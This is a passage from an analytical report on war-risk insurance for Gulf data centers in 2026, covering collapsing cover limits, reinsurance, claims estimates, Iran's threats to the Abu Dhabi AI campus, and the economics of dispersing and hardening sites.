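A policy can also pay its full limit when only a small part of the site is destroyed. On a $1 billion data center, a fire that ruins a tenth of the value uses up a $100 million policy, and one small drone might be enough to start it. Benyon, writing in the trade magazine Global Reinsurance in September, reported an analysis by Synthetik, which models such attacks for insurers. According to the analysis, damage usually stays local if the outer structure holds, but it can spread across much of the building if the weapon breaks through and the blast develops inside. Small differences in where a drone hits can therefore change the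 loss enormously. Jerry Smith of the advisory firm Blackthorn said on a podcast that Benyon quotes that an attacker can put the whole site out of operation by breaking only key components, such as the cooling.

Winston Ma's count of three damaged data centers out of 233, or 1.3%, is a poor basis for pricing war cover. It is close to the 1.9% in the invented split, and if it were an annual rate of loss, a 5% premium rate would look nearly four times too high. But the first three hits came within about two days, and nobody knows how often such a war will happen. Ma also counts a small server room belonging to a local company the same as an Amazon site. The drones significantly impaired two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE, while most owners in the Gulf lost nothing. An average over the two groups is of little use to an underwriter who has to quote for one of them.

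The owners who most wanted cover were also more likely than average to be hit. The Financial Times reported in March that insurers and brokers had received hundreds of requests for political violence and terrorism insurance. The requests were for data centers, energy projects, pipelines, ports and hotels, and many came from Western companies, according to the summary in Business Insurance's *Insurers see surge of political violence cover requests* (2026). Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted more of the story, adds that the broker Bowring Marsh alone had more than 50 requests within days, including some for solar projects in Saudi Arabia and hotels in Bahrain and Qatar. Their owners worried about both direct hits and falling debris from intercepted missiles. An insurer that charges the average price for the region will lose money if mainly the likely targets apply.

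### Why capacity fell so far

At the April rate, $3 billion of cover would have earned insurers $150 million a year, compared with at most $7.5 million before the war. Yet the maximum cover available fell by about 97%, although a price that high would normally attract sellers. Much of the fall was due to policies already in force.

Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies active in the Middle East at the old, lower premiums. Middle East Insurance Review's *ME conflict* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put the potential exposure to war on land at $70 billion to $80 billion. Insurers of ships can usually cancel war cover at a week's notice and offer it again at a new price, but insurers of property on land were committed until their policies ran out. If all $50 billion had been sold at 0.25%, insurers would have collected $125 million a year in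 premiums, less than the cost of rebuilding one large data center.

Those old policies also used up insurers' capacity to sell new ones. For example, an insurer might have sold $450 million of Gulf cover before the war, under a $500 million limit set by its board. If the board cut the limit to $400 million after the first strikes, the insurer would be $50 million over it and could not sell another policy at any price until enough of the old ones expired.

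Boards had good reason to lower their ceilings. One campaign had hit hotels, refineries, ports, airports and data centers in several countries within a fortnight, so an insurer was likely to face losses on its Gulf policies at the same time. The same insurers often cover aircraft and ships in the region too, and could lose on all of these in one night. Guy Carpenter estimated that aircraft worth about $35 billion could be on the ground at eight of the region's largest airports, and that ships' hulls were worth more than $45 billion on top of that.

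Data centers make the problem harder to see. Benyon reports that the insurer MS Amlin has warned that one facility can appear in an insurer's property, cyber, credit and political risk business at the same time. A team that sells property cover may not know that colleagues have insured a bank's loan to the same site. In *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, the law firm Browne Jacobson called this kind of hidden accumulation the market's most significant blind spot.

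Insurers had been wary of selling annual policies in earlier wars too. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, most were reluctant to sell the usual twelve months of political violence cover because the fighting might spread across the Middle East, according to S&P Global (2023). An insurer that expects the war to change within three months takes a large risk by fixing a price for a year.

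Some insurers in Ukraine later found a way to sell war cover on land again. World Finance's *The business of insuring conflict* describes the rules at INGO, one of the country's three largest insurers. INGO began in 2023 with a limit of $250,000 per policy and has been working towards $500,000 per site. It insures nothing within 100 kilometers of the front line, and suspends cover if the front comes within 50 kilometers. The cover is for small and medium-sized businesses, its limits are tiny, and the method depends on the front line staying roughly where it is. The Gulf states have no front line, and Iran's longer-range drones can reach all of them, so an underwriter cannot use distance in the same way to separate safer sites from dangerous ones.

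### What reinsurers did

Reports about reinsurers in 2026 seem to conflict. In March the data company GlobalData said that reinsurers in the region were raising premiums, tightening terms and reducing capacity (Bolivar, 2026, *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market*). A few weeks later, *Reinsurance Rates Continued Softening During April Renewals, Despite Iran War* (Insurance Journal, 2026) cited several brokers who had seen no effect from the war on contracts renewed on 1 April.

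Both can be true because insurers can buy reinsurance in two ways. A treaty covers all of an insurer's policies of a certain kind, usually for a year, and the reinsurer doesn't choose the individual sites. Facultative reinsurance covers a single site, and the reinsurer can refuse it. Dubai is a center for facultative reinsurance of war and political violence risks, according to Global Reinsurance's *Re/insurance broker comments highlights pricing volatility and tighter terms as market adjusts*. Insurers there then use treaties to pass on part of the risk they have accepted.

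Reinsurance treaties mostly continued to cover the region. Critchley said that reinsurers had shown no intention of excluding all of it, unlike at the start of the Ukraine war. Guy Carpenter reported that it had kept exclusions for the conflict out of its clients' contracts, although a broker has an interest in saying so. But the April renewals were a limited test. *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a late-May report from Howden Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Howden, estimates that only about a quarter of the relevant marine, energy and terrorism programs renewed then. Most of the others had fixed their terms before the war.

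Reinsurance for individual sites became scarce much faster. Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion*, on the July renewals, says that most reinsurers in the region stopped considering new requests right after the strikes escalated, then resumed gradually and unevenly. Some were receiving more than 50 submissions a day, and some would consider only firm orders, which the buyer had already committed to place. Many still declined anything with Western interests, as well as airports, refineries, desalination plants and ports. Howden Re does not list data centers, but an American cloud company's site would have fallen under the restriction on Western interests.

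Size mattered as well. Howden Re found that buyers seeking a modest limit for one location had much more success than those with large programs across many sites. A Gulf hotel could probably get cover by July, but a hyperscaler with several billion-dollar buildings had more difficulty because of both its nationality and its size.

Reinsurers also raised their attachment points, the size of loss at which they begin to pay. If an attachment point rises from $10 million to $20 million, the insurer bears an extra $10 million of each large loss. Recamara, in *War‑risk repricing gathers pace as Gulf tensions disrupt global insurance markets*, had reported in March that the rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected higher attachment points, mainly for shipping. An insurer that bears more of each loss tends to take a smaller share of each policy, so a broker needs more insurers to assemble the same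 $100 million.

### Claims against premiums

In early April Peiser said that even if the fighting stopped that day, insured losses in the Middle East would exceed those from Ukraine, which he put at $750 million after four years of war. Insurers had sold far less war cover in Ukraine. The insurer Allianz Commercial was more cautious in a May report, saying that losses from the Middle East could be larger, according to a summary by InsuranceAsia News.

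Later estimates were well above $750 million. Howden Re's May report cited an estimate of $2 billion to $3 billion in political violence claims, compared with $1.5 billion to $2 billion in annual worldwide premiums for the entire class. In its July review, Howden Re said insured losses could exceed $3 billion. By September, Marsh Re (formerly Guy Carpenter) described losses of more than $2 billion, compared with about $2.5 billion in annual premiums. That would probably make 2026 the market's first loss-making year since the September 2001 attacks, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *Middle East losses push WTPV market toward first unprofitable year since 9/11* (2026).

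These estimates differ more than they appear to, because one puts claims at 200% of premium ($3 billion against $1.5 billion) and the other at 80% ($2 billion against $2.5 billion). At 80%, insurers still lose money after paying commission, expenses and claims from the rest of the world, but it's an ordinary bad year. The firms may count different policies, which may explain part of the gap.

The comparison with Ukraine also depends on definitions. Howden Re puts political violence losses there at $1.5 billion, twice Peiser's figure, so a $3 billion loss in the Gulf would be either two or four times the Ukrainian loss. A chart in the same report puts Ukraine losses across all kinds of insurance at $22.2 billion, adjusted for inflation. Aircraft stranded in Russia account for a large part of the difference. Howden Re quotes the trade publication Insurance Insider, which expected the Middle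 East war to become the costliest event ever for the political violence market, but Howden Re's chart shows a larger loss from the 2019 riots in Chile, $3.5 billion compared with $3 billion for the war. Ordinary property policies often cover riots, so insurers outside the political violence market may have paid much of the Chilean loss.

Individual companies reported far smaller sums for the first quarter. Munich Re set aside about €90 million for claims it might have to pay, a figure its executive Andrew Buchanan described to World Finance as very cautious. QBE estimated about $60 million, Axis reported $15 million, and Everest reported $90 million for the war and several other events together. Hannover Re had received hardly any specific claims. Howden Re, which collected these statements, warns that they may include other kinds of insurance. Even so, they add up to less than about $300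 million. The rest of the market-wide estimates may lie with Lloyd's syndicates and other insurers that do not publish quarterly results, or in claims that owners had not yet filed. The estimates may also be too high. Browne Jacobson noted in June that Lloyd's did not think the event serious enough to require the special return it demands after major losses.

Owners and governments had reasons not to disclose damage. Bilal Bassiouni of the advisory firm Pangea-Risk told Dyson (2026) that Gulf states might under-report it to protect their reputation for safety. Dyson also reports that the rating agency Moody's expected one of the first large claims to come from the refineries of Bahrain's state energy company, Bapco. Nobody has published the share of claims that came from data centers. Amazon's sites are the best-known data center losses, but if Amazon had no war cover, they added nothing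 to the claims total.

The claims are a better check on the April price than a count of buildings. Dividing $2 billion to $3 billion of losses by the $50 billion to $80 billion of cover in force gives 2.5% to 6%, so a rate of 5% would roughly have paid the claims from one such war every year, before expenses. An underwriter who expected a war like this every five years would need only about 1% to cover claims on an average Gulf property, and could profit greatly at 5%. Owners of US data centers in the Gulf couldn't expect the average price, though, because Iran had singled out sites like theirs.

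New sellers seem to have made a similar calculation. Lancashire, a specialist insurer with little business in the Middle East, increased its war and political violence cover, according to Howden Re. Mosaic, another specialist, did too. Hiscox set up a separate vehicle that let outside investors take on Middle East risk and kept that risk off its own balance sheet. Lancashire's case fits the explanation for the shortage, because it had sold few policies at the old price and so had room to sell at the new one.

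### From the April truce to the January 2027 renewals

The United States and Iran announced a ceasefire on 8 April. In late March, Critchley had predicted that prices would ease fairly quickly if the conflict calmed down, but would not return to their pre-war level. Howden Re's log of incidents lists no strike on land in the Gulf states between 9 April and 27 May, though attacks on ships continued and US forces struck southern Iran again on 27 May. In the same report, Howden Re still rated the stress on political violence insurance as "extreme" and described prices as "multiples" of what they had been.

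Underwriters had little reason to trust the truce, and they had to price a one-year policy sold at the start of July for the possibility that the truce would fail. The two governments' preliminary agreement did not settle Iran's nuclear program, sanctions or regional security. Jack Kennedy, a country risk analyst at S&P Global, said in June that renewed escalation would remain likely without a broader deal, and that a long-term deal was unlikely. Wells (2026) reported in *PV&T reinsurance market contended with ‘unusually dynamic’ environment at July 1* that the two sides set up an emergency hotline after talks in Doha at the start of July, while Iran's military threatened to extend the range of its missiles. Howden Re's Wajih Tabbara said that underwriters were working from a list of targets that could change within 24 hours.

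Willis, part of WTW, expected political risk insurance in Gulf countries to rise in price by up to 20% to 30%, according to *Geopolitical instability, digital infrastructure are reshaping global insurance markets* (2026). That is far less than a twentyfold rise, probably because these policies also cover risks that the drone strikes did not affect, such as a government refusing to let money leave the country. World Finance reported that insurers had stopped charging airlines extra for flights to most of the Middle East after the ceasefire. By the fourth quarter, airlines were hoping for cuts of 10% to 15% in their war premiums, according to Insurance Insider's *Q4 airline renewals*. An airline can fly its aircraft out when a war begins, and its insurer can revise the terms at seven days' notice, but neither is possible with a data center on an annual policy.

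No later public figure is known for the price or maximum amount of cover for Gulf data centers. In May, Howden Re scored the availability of political violence cover for them on a scale from 0 to 10, but it calls such scores subjective, and they cannot be converted into dollars. More than $100 million of cover was probably available by the autumn, since reinsurers had reopened and new insurers had arrived, but how much more is a guess. The 5% rate dates from the fifth week of the war, so using it as the price in December 2026 assumes that rates had not changed in eight months.

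Rates were falling in most major kinds of insurance and reinsurance in those months, according to Howden Re's half-year review of company earnings (2026). Guy Carpenter's *Global Specialties 2026 Market Update* (2026) singled out war, terrorism and political violence as a market with "mixed conditions". The headline of Intelligent Insurer's *War reinsurance losses top $2bn as new capacity enters market* (2026) names two opposing pressures on prices. Losses push prices up because insurers want to earn the money back, while new competitors push them down.

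Aon expanded its general insurance program for data centers outside the war zone to $5 billion, Benyon reported in September. The program covers risks including construction, property damage, lost income and terrorism. Its limit is fifty times the maximum that Peiser had quoted for war cover in the Gulf, but the products are different, and Benyon doesn't mention war among the risks Aon's program covers.

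In September, Howden published *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*, a study of the data center boom. According to *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026), the study lists conflict among several dangers that cluster across sites in ways that can't be seen from any single owner's insurance program. Its main example is the strikes on Amazon, which Rosanes calls the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers. Rosanes adds that further strikes hit facilities in Bahrain and Dubai in the following weeks.

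The study's detailed mapping covers American weather. Howden compared the locations of US data centers with government storm records and found that 20 locations accounted for about 80% of the floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail in ten years. Howden argues that capital markets are well suited to absorb natural disaster losses at data centers, according to *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks* (Willard, 2026). Investors can price a storm bond from decades of records, but they have data from only one war on drone attacks against data centers, and the attacker can choose different buildings next time. Howden's finding on conflict therefore supports the case that accumulation is a serious problem, but it doesn't much help an underwriter set the rate.

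Most reinsurance treaties renew on 1 January, and talks on the 2027 contracts were under way in the autumn. Intelligent Insurer's *Data centres*, published for the industry's October meeting in Baden-Baden, presented data centers as the next great accumulation challenge. Guy Carpenter's *2027 Renewal Outlook Driving Impact through Insight* (2026) forecast growth in total reinsurance capital and a further fall in property rates, but listed war and political violence among the pressures on supply chains. For many reinsurers, the January talks are the first chance to change terms for Gulf land war cover agreed before the strikes. They could still add the regional exclusions they left out in April, and an insurer that lost its reinsurance this way would have to cut its Gulf business again.

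The danger persisted. On 11 November an unidentified projectile hit a vessel about 14 nautical miles off the UAE emirate of Ras Al-Khaimah and set it on fire, according to Insurance Journal's *Vessel on Fire After Being Struck off UAE's Ras Al-Khaimah* (2026).

Insurers should still regain some room under their limits for the Gulf as annual policies from before the war expire, which all of them will by the end of February 2027. Some property owners have had war cover at about 0.25% of the insured value throughout the fighting, and will have to renew at the price at that time. For a $1 billion site insured in full, even a rate of 1% would raise the annual premium from $2.5 million to $10 million, if enough insurers would take part.

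## The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi: insuring, hardening and dispersing a single target

The first phase of the AI campus outside Abu Dhabi will cost about $30 billion, compared with $1 billion for the site in the earlier examples. At the limits insurers offered in April 2026, its owner could have insured about a third of one percent of that value against war. Iran has published satellite pictures of the campus alongside a threat. According to Reuters, the United Arab Emirates is considering spreading later phases over several sites, putting some halls underground and adding air defenses.

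### What G42 is building

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the UAE-US AI Campus, unveiled in May 2025, as five gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles, with nuclear, solar and gas power. Five gigawatts is close to the full output of the UAE's only nuclear power station. Only US hyperscalers and approved cloud companies may use the computers.

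G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother, is building the campus. He is also the national security adviser, so he presumably has some say in where the country's air defenses go, which few owners of insured property have.

Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, is a one-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Khazna, a G42 company, is putting up the buildings in five stages of 200 megawatts. The project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name, though most coverage still uses it.

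State-backed firms kept building through the war, after adding measures to protect workers at its peak, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in early September in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The opening date has slipped slightly. In December 2025 an Abu Dhabi official promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and in September Khazna told Fattah and colleagues it would deliver in the fourth quarter.

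The war may have nothing to do with the delay. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the research group's directory of large data centers, notes that a similar project in the emirate of Ajman was already running more than a year late. If the war did hold up the work without damaging the site, delay-in-start-up insurance would probably pay nothing.

On 18 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computers running. It expected the first two buildings to open around 1 December, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, so the forecast is not evidence of progress since the war began. As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement of an opening. G42 gave a date of about October 2028 for the full gigawatt in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), while Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028.

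The $30 billion figure comes from Reuters and roughly matches the figure the UAE's AI minister gave in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for the gigawatt and $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. A gigawatt of buildings and power equipment without chips normally costs well under half of $30 billion, so both gigawatt figures presumably include chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well as the buildings. If so, G42 would bear almost all of the physical loss.

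At $30 billion per gigawatt, the complete campus would cost $150 billion.

### Iran's threats to the companies and the site

On 31 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies whose facilities they would treat as legitimate targets. The New Arab's *Iran just threatened to attack US companies* (2026) counts 16 American companies, though press reports often call all 18 American. The other two, G42 and the security firm Spire Solutions, are based in the UAE. The list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) includes G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE, but not the other two, OpenAI and SoftBank.

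The Guards said that from the evening of 1 April they would hit one facility of a company on their list "for every assassination in Iran", and they told people living within a kilometer of these facilities to leave. Amazon was not on the list, yet an Iranian attack damaged its Bahrain site the next day. Underwriters therefore had no reason to give unlisted companies a discount.

In a video released three days after the list, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would retaliate against power plants, energy infrastructure and technology companies in the region with American shareholders. These would face "complete and utter annihilation". According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), the video then cut to a satellite image of the construction site with the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight,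 though hidden by Google". The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) calls this the first time the Guards had singled out a particular installation.

The threat makes the insurer's problem worse because Iran promised to attack the campus in the same circumstances in which it would attack the region's power stations and every other company with American shareholders. An underwriter with policies on several of those sites would expect the claims to arrive together, based on Iran's stated plans rather than a statistical model.

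The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire five days after the video, and there is no known attack on the campus itself. But in July Iran said it had fired missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to two of them. Fattah and colleagues reported that Iran and the United States were again exchanging strikes around the start of September.

The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran targeted during the war. An air base usually has better air defenses than an industrial estate, but it also attracts missiles, some of which miss or fall as debris. In early April Iran said it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. The city's media office called this fake news, then confirmed a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building, according to w.media. The Center for Strategic and International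 Studies, a Washington research institute, counted 29 technology facilities on Iran's target list in March, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites that count and the view of Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, that commercial data centers "lack dedicated air defenses".

### Value against cover

The sum at risk in an attack on the campus depends on how many buildings the attack reaches. The first phase alone will have about ten, and a single Iranian Shahed drone of the kind that hit Amazon would wreck part of one. Estimates usually put the price of each drone in the tens of thousands of dollars. An analyst whom Reuters quoted in the spring asked a good question, "who's going to insure a $20bn facility in the Middle East" if a $5,000 drone can destroy it, but assumed a drone that is cheaper and more destructive than the Shahed.

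The table compares different parts of the campus with the two insurance limits that Aon's Joe Peiser quoted in April, $3 billion before the war and $100 million at the time. The first two rows use Epoch AI's costs. The last column applies Peiser's 5% rate to the full value, although nobody was selling that much cover.

| Part of the campus | Value | Covered by $100 million | Covered by $3 billion | Yearly premium for full cover at 5% |
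|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-megawatt building with chips | $3.8 billion | 2.6% | 79% | $190 million |
| First 200 megawatts | $7.6 billion | 1.3% | 39% | $380 million |
| First phase, Reuters' figure | $30 billion | 0.33% | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| First phase, Epoch AI's figure | $37.9 billion | 0.26% | 7.9% | $1.9 billion |

A premium of $1.5 billion would roughly equal the lower estimates of what buyers worldwide pay for political violence insurance in a year. That market could not absorb such a policy. If one finished building burned down with its chips inside, the $3.8 billion loss would exceed Howden Re's estimate of $2 billion to $3 billion for all political violence claims from the war up to May.

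The $3 billion limit available before the war would have paid for most of one building, and an owner who thought an attack was unlikely to destroy more than one could have considered the campus adequately insured. In April the same owner could insure less than 3% of a single building.

These percentages describe the market's maximum. What war cover G42 actually has is unknown, and it may have none.

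### Very large campuses are underinsured everywhere

Owners of the biggest campuses can't insure them for their full value against fire either, even in places with no prospect of war. *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, an article in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record, quotes Sedat Kunt, who leads construction insurance at the broker Marsh: "You can't really buy $20 billion insurance on a $20 billion project." He said the projects he sees are now worth $5 billion to $25 billion, up from $1 billion to $2.5 billion two years earlier.

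Insurers have responded by basing the limit on the probable maximum loss, an engineer's estimate of the largest loss that a fire or storm is likely to cause. A fire in one hall might destroy that building but rarely crosses an open road to the next. For a $10 billion project, Kunt starts at a limit of $2.5 billion and adjusts it after detailed modeling. Marsh's limits for very large data centers mostly fall between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion, and Kunt knew of only three policies in the industry above $5 billion. Insurers would offer higher limits, perhaps $8 billion or $9 billion, if owners didn't also want cover for income lost if the site opens late. On a large campus, the lost rent can come close to the cost of construction.

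Patricia Kwan, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, told the magazine that the insured part of a very large campus is "only a third, maybe at best half" of its value. By her estimate, half to two thirds is uninsured. The magazine's subheading reverses this, giving the uninsured part as a third to a half. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, also gives a lower figure than Kwan's, that up to half may be uninsured.

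Even Kwan's estimate of a third looks generous for a site as large as Abu Dhabi's. A third of $30 billion is $10 billion, more than Kunt thought he could place on the easiest terms. The estimate fits a $10 billion campus much better. Marsh's usual limits would cover 5% to 12% of the first phase. Abu Dhabi has one advantage over American sites, where engineers have to assume a bigger loss because a single tornado can hit several buildings. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, estimates that about 40% of US data center capacity could be in areas with frequent tornadoes.

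The largest data centers are worth more than anything insurers are used to covering. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, the largest bridges and tunnels can need limits of $5 billion to $10 billion, while a single data center location can now reach $20 billion to $30 billion. S&P Global Ratings expects the gap in coverage to persist and owners to keep much of the risk in captives, insurance companies that a business sets up to insure itself. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) puts the construction cost of the largest sites above $20 billion and says chips and other equipment can double that. It also reports that lenders ask for limits equal to the full construction cost, but insurers can supply only a fraction of that at competitive rates.

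Several parties may also insure property on the same campus, and Caroline St. Clair of Aon told Engineering News-Record that their combined values can easily exceed $50 billion. Owners sometimes present the building, the equipment and the power plant to insurers as separate programs, which Swiss Re identifies as another way exposure at a single site can build up unnoticed. The same could easily happen at the Abu Dhabi campus, which has its own power supply and many partners.

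A $2.5 billion limit on a $10 billion campus is reasonable for fire, because a fire is unlikely to spread across the open ground between the halls. That ground gives almost no protection against an attacker, who can send one drone to each of ten buildings on the same night, or return the following week for the ones still standing. The shortage of cover is therefore more serious in wartime, when the uninsured losses are no longer unlikely and an enemy has announced that it intends to cause them.

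Aon's enlarged program doesn't appear to help. *Aon expands data centre insurance cover to USD $5 billion* (Tarre, 2026) mentions neither war nor the Gulf, and puts terrorism cover at up to $1 billion, through other Aon arrangements. An owner in Abu Dhabi with the whole package could therefore have $5 billion of cover for a fire and $1 billion for a terrorist bombing, but none for an Iranian strike. Marsh's rival program, Nimbus, offers up to $2.7 billion for projects in the United States, Britain, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, but lists no Gulf country.

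### The reported redesign

Six people familiar with the matter, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, told Reuters anonymously that the UAE was quietly revising the plans. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The Straits Times carried the agency's 11 September report as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

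Officials were also considering building some of the halls underground and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is much closer to Iran than the Abu Dhabi site, so defenders there would have less warning and would have to rely on the rock for protection. Three of the people said the redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment for electronic jamming. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

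G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that "the project's specifics are subject to continuous review" to meet the security standards of critical infrastructure. This is compatible with nearly everything in the Reuters report, in which two sources said that the first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection against air attack, and only the later phases would move. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the plan to move them. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how it would affect the cost and timetable.

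The reported changes also fit what the UAE is considering for other infrastructure. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai may put parts of its new main airport below ground.

### Ten sites instead of one

Suppose that G42 could divide the $30 billion first phase among ten sites of $3 billion each. The largest loss from destroying one site falls by nine tenths. The expected loss doesn't change, as long as each dollar of equipment is as likely to be destroyed as before. With an annual chance of 1%:

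- one campus: 1% × $30 billion = $300 million a year;
- ten sites: 10 × 1% × $3 billion = $300 million a year.

Splitting the campus into ten sites can still lower the price of insurance, because insurers may need less capital. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that war breaks out in one year out of 20 and each site then has a 20% chance of destruction, which gives the same 1% annual risk. Suppose also that insurers hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in European regulation, and pay shareholders 8% a year on it. The single campus needs $30 billion of capital. If a war hits each of the ten sites independently, the chance of losing five or more in a year is only about 1 in 600, so enough capital to cover four sites is sufficient.

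| | One campus | Ten sites, hit independently during a war | Ten sites that fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 1% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Capital behind the policies | $30 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| Premium before expenses | $2.7 billion | $1.26 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Rate on line | 9% | 4.2% | 9% |

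The owner of ten separate sites would lose something more often but would very rarely lose half of the total, and insurers could charge less than half as much. That benefit disappears entirely if the sites are all lost together. The real figures are presumably somewhere between those in the second and third columns, though Amazon's loss of two of its three UAE zones suggests that separate sites can be lost together. But an enemy has a limited number of missiles and would need more of them to hit ten targets across the country than to hit one.

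Splitting the campus into ten sites may not increase its total cover, because insurers may cap what they offer for the whole country. At April's limit of $100 million per site, ten sites could have had $1 billion of cover, ten times as much as one campus. But a broker would approach the same insurers for all ten, and if they treated the UAE as one risk, they might have offered only $100 million for the whole group. Even at the pre-war limit of $3 billion per site, insuring all ten would have meant $30 billion of cover for one company, when Peiser put all the war policies in force in the Middle East at $50 billion.

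The reported plan would also disperse the campus much less than ten small sites would, because the first phase stays where it is. If the other four gigawatts cost $120 billion and G42 spread them over ten sites, each would be worth $12 billion, four times the $3 billion maximum that insurers would cover before the war. G42 would need forty sites to bring each one down to that limit.

Spreading data centers out also doesn't protect them if they share a power supply. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) argues that accumulation follows networks such as power grids as well as geography. Ten data centers that draw on the same few power stations could all lose power after one attack on those stations, and power stations came first in Zolfaghari's list of targets. To insure the lost income, the owner would need a supplier extension that included war. Giving each site its own power supply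 would remove the shared risk but add to the cost.

Dispersal has other drawbacks. Ten sites need ten sets of guards and substations, and each site needs air defenses that the country also needs for its airports and desalination plants. If the UAE can't defend them all as well as it could defend one campus, the chance of a hit rises and so does the expected loss. Training a large AI model also works best when all the chips are close together on very fast connections. Answering users' questions is easier to split up, and the US Department of Commerce described the campus largely as a base for quick service to the almost half of humanity living within 2,000 miles. A network of smaller sites would suit that purpose reasonably well.

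### What hardening would cost, and what it would stop

Integrated Security Systems told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and shielding for servers could add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data center. This is the only public estimate of the cost of protecting Gulf data centers, and the firm has a reason to make hardening sound affordable because it sells ballistic and blast-proof panels. The estimate evidently leaves out tunnels and missile batteries, and it isn't clear whether the percentage applies to the building alone or to the chips as well.

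If the added cost of hardening applies to everything in the first phase, it would come to a one-time $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. Full war cover at the April rate would have cost $1.5 billion a year. Hardening can't fully replace insurance, because the owner would still need money to rebuild if a missile got over the walls. If it could, the owner would recover the cost in 12 to 17 months.

A fairer comparison spreads the cost over the life of the building. Repaid over 15 years at 7% interest, the hardening comes to about $165 million to $230 million a year. If the expected loss from war is again $300 million a year, hardening would have to prevent 55% to 77% of it to pay for itself, which would be difficult with walls and panels. If the expected loss were $900 million, preventing 18% to 26% would be enough. At the pre-war price of 0.25%, full cover would have cost only $75 million a year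 if insurers had offered it, and few owners would have spent two or three times that on hardening.

How much loss the measures prevent depends on the weapon. No one has published tests of these measures on data centers, so the table's entries are inferences from how the weapons work.

| What hits the site | Walls and blast panels | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire or a vehicle bomb at the fence | Stop most of the damage | Guards and distance from the road |
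| Debris from an intercepted drone | Protect the sides of the building | A stronger roof |
| A drone that explodes nearby | Reduce the damage | Shielding for outdoor cooling and power equipment |
| A Shahed drone that hits the roof | Do little | A thick concrete roof, jamming, interceptors |
| A ballistic missile | Do almost nothing | Missile defenses, or a hall deep inside rock |

A Shahed usually carries about 50 kilograms of explosive and dives at its target from above, so a perimeter wall won't stop it. Iran's larger ballistic missiles carry at least ten times as much and arrive at several times the speed of sound. The measures in the 5% to 7% estimate would have been most useful against the drone that damaged one of Amazon's Bahrain sites in March by striking nearby. They would have been least useful in July, if Iran used missiles then, as it says.

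Jamming works against drones that navigate by satellite, less well against those with other guidance and hardly at all against ballistic missiles. Interceptors can stop all of these weapons but may run out during a long barrage, and falling debris can still cause damage. According to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*, experts thought that the UAE might have to put dedicated air defenses around its server farms. The UAE can buy missile batteries, probably at the taxpayer's expense, which gives G42 an option that the private owner of a single commercial data center doesn't have.

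Burying the halls protects the chips, the most expensive part, but not the equipment that cools them. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to release almost a gigawatt of it at the surface, through equipment that a drone can reach. Damage to that equipment would stop the computers without destroying them. The owner would lose months of income, which is expensive but much better than losing billions of dollars' worth of chips.

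Hardening can also make a small insurance policy more useful. Suppose a drone breaks through an ordinary roof and starts a fire that ruins $400 million of equipment, while a stronger roof and fire-resistant inner walls would limit the damage to $80 million. A $100 million policy would pay a quarter of the first loss and, apart from the deductible, all of the second. An underwriter who accepted the engineers' estimates might also charge less than 5%, though the part of the price that reflects accumulation would remain. If a missile destroyed a whole building, the loss would still be nearly forty times the policy limit, and G42 would have to cover the rest from its own funds or get it from the state.

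## Lending against a partly insured data center: Humain's fundraising in Saudi Arabia

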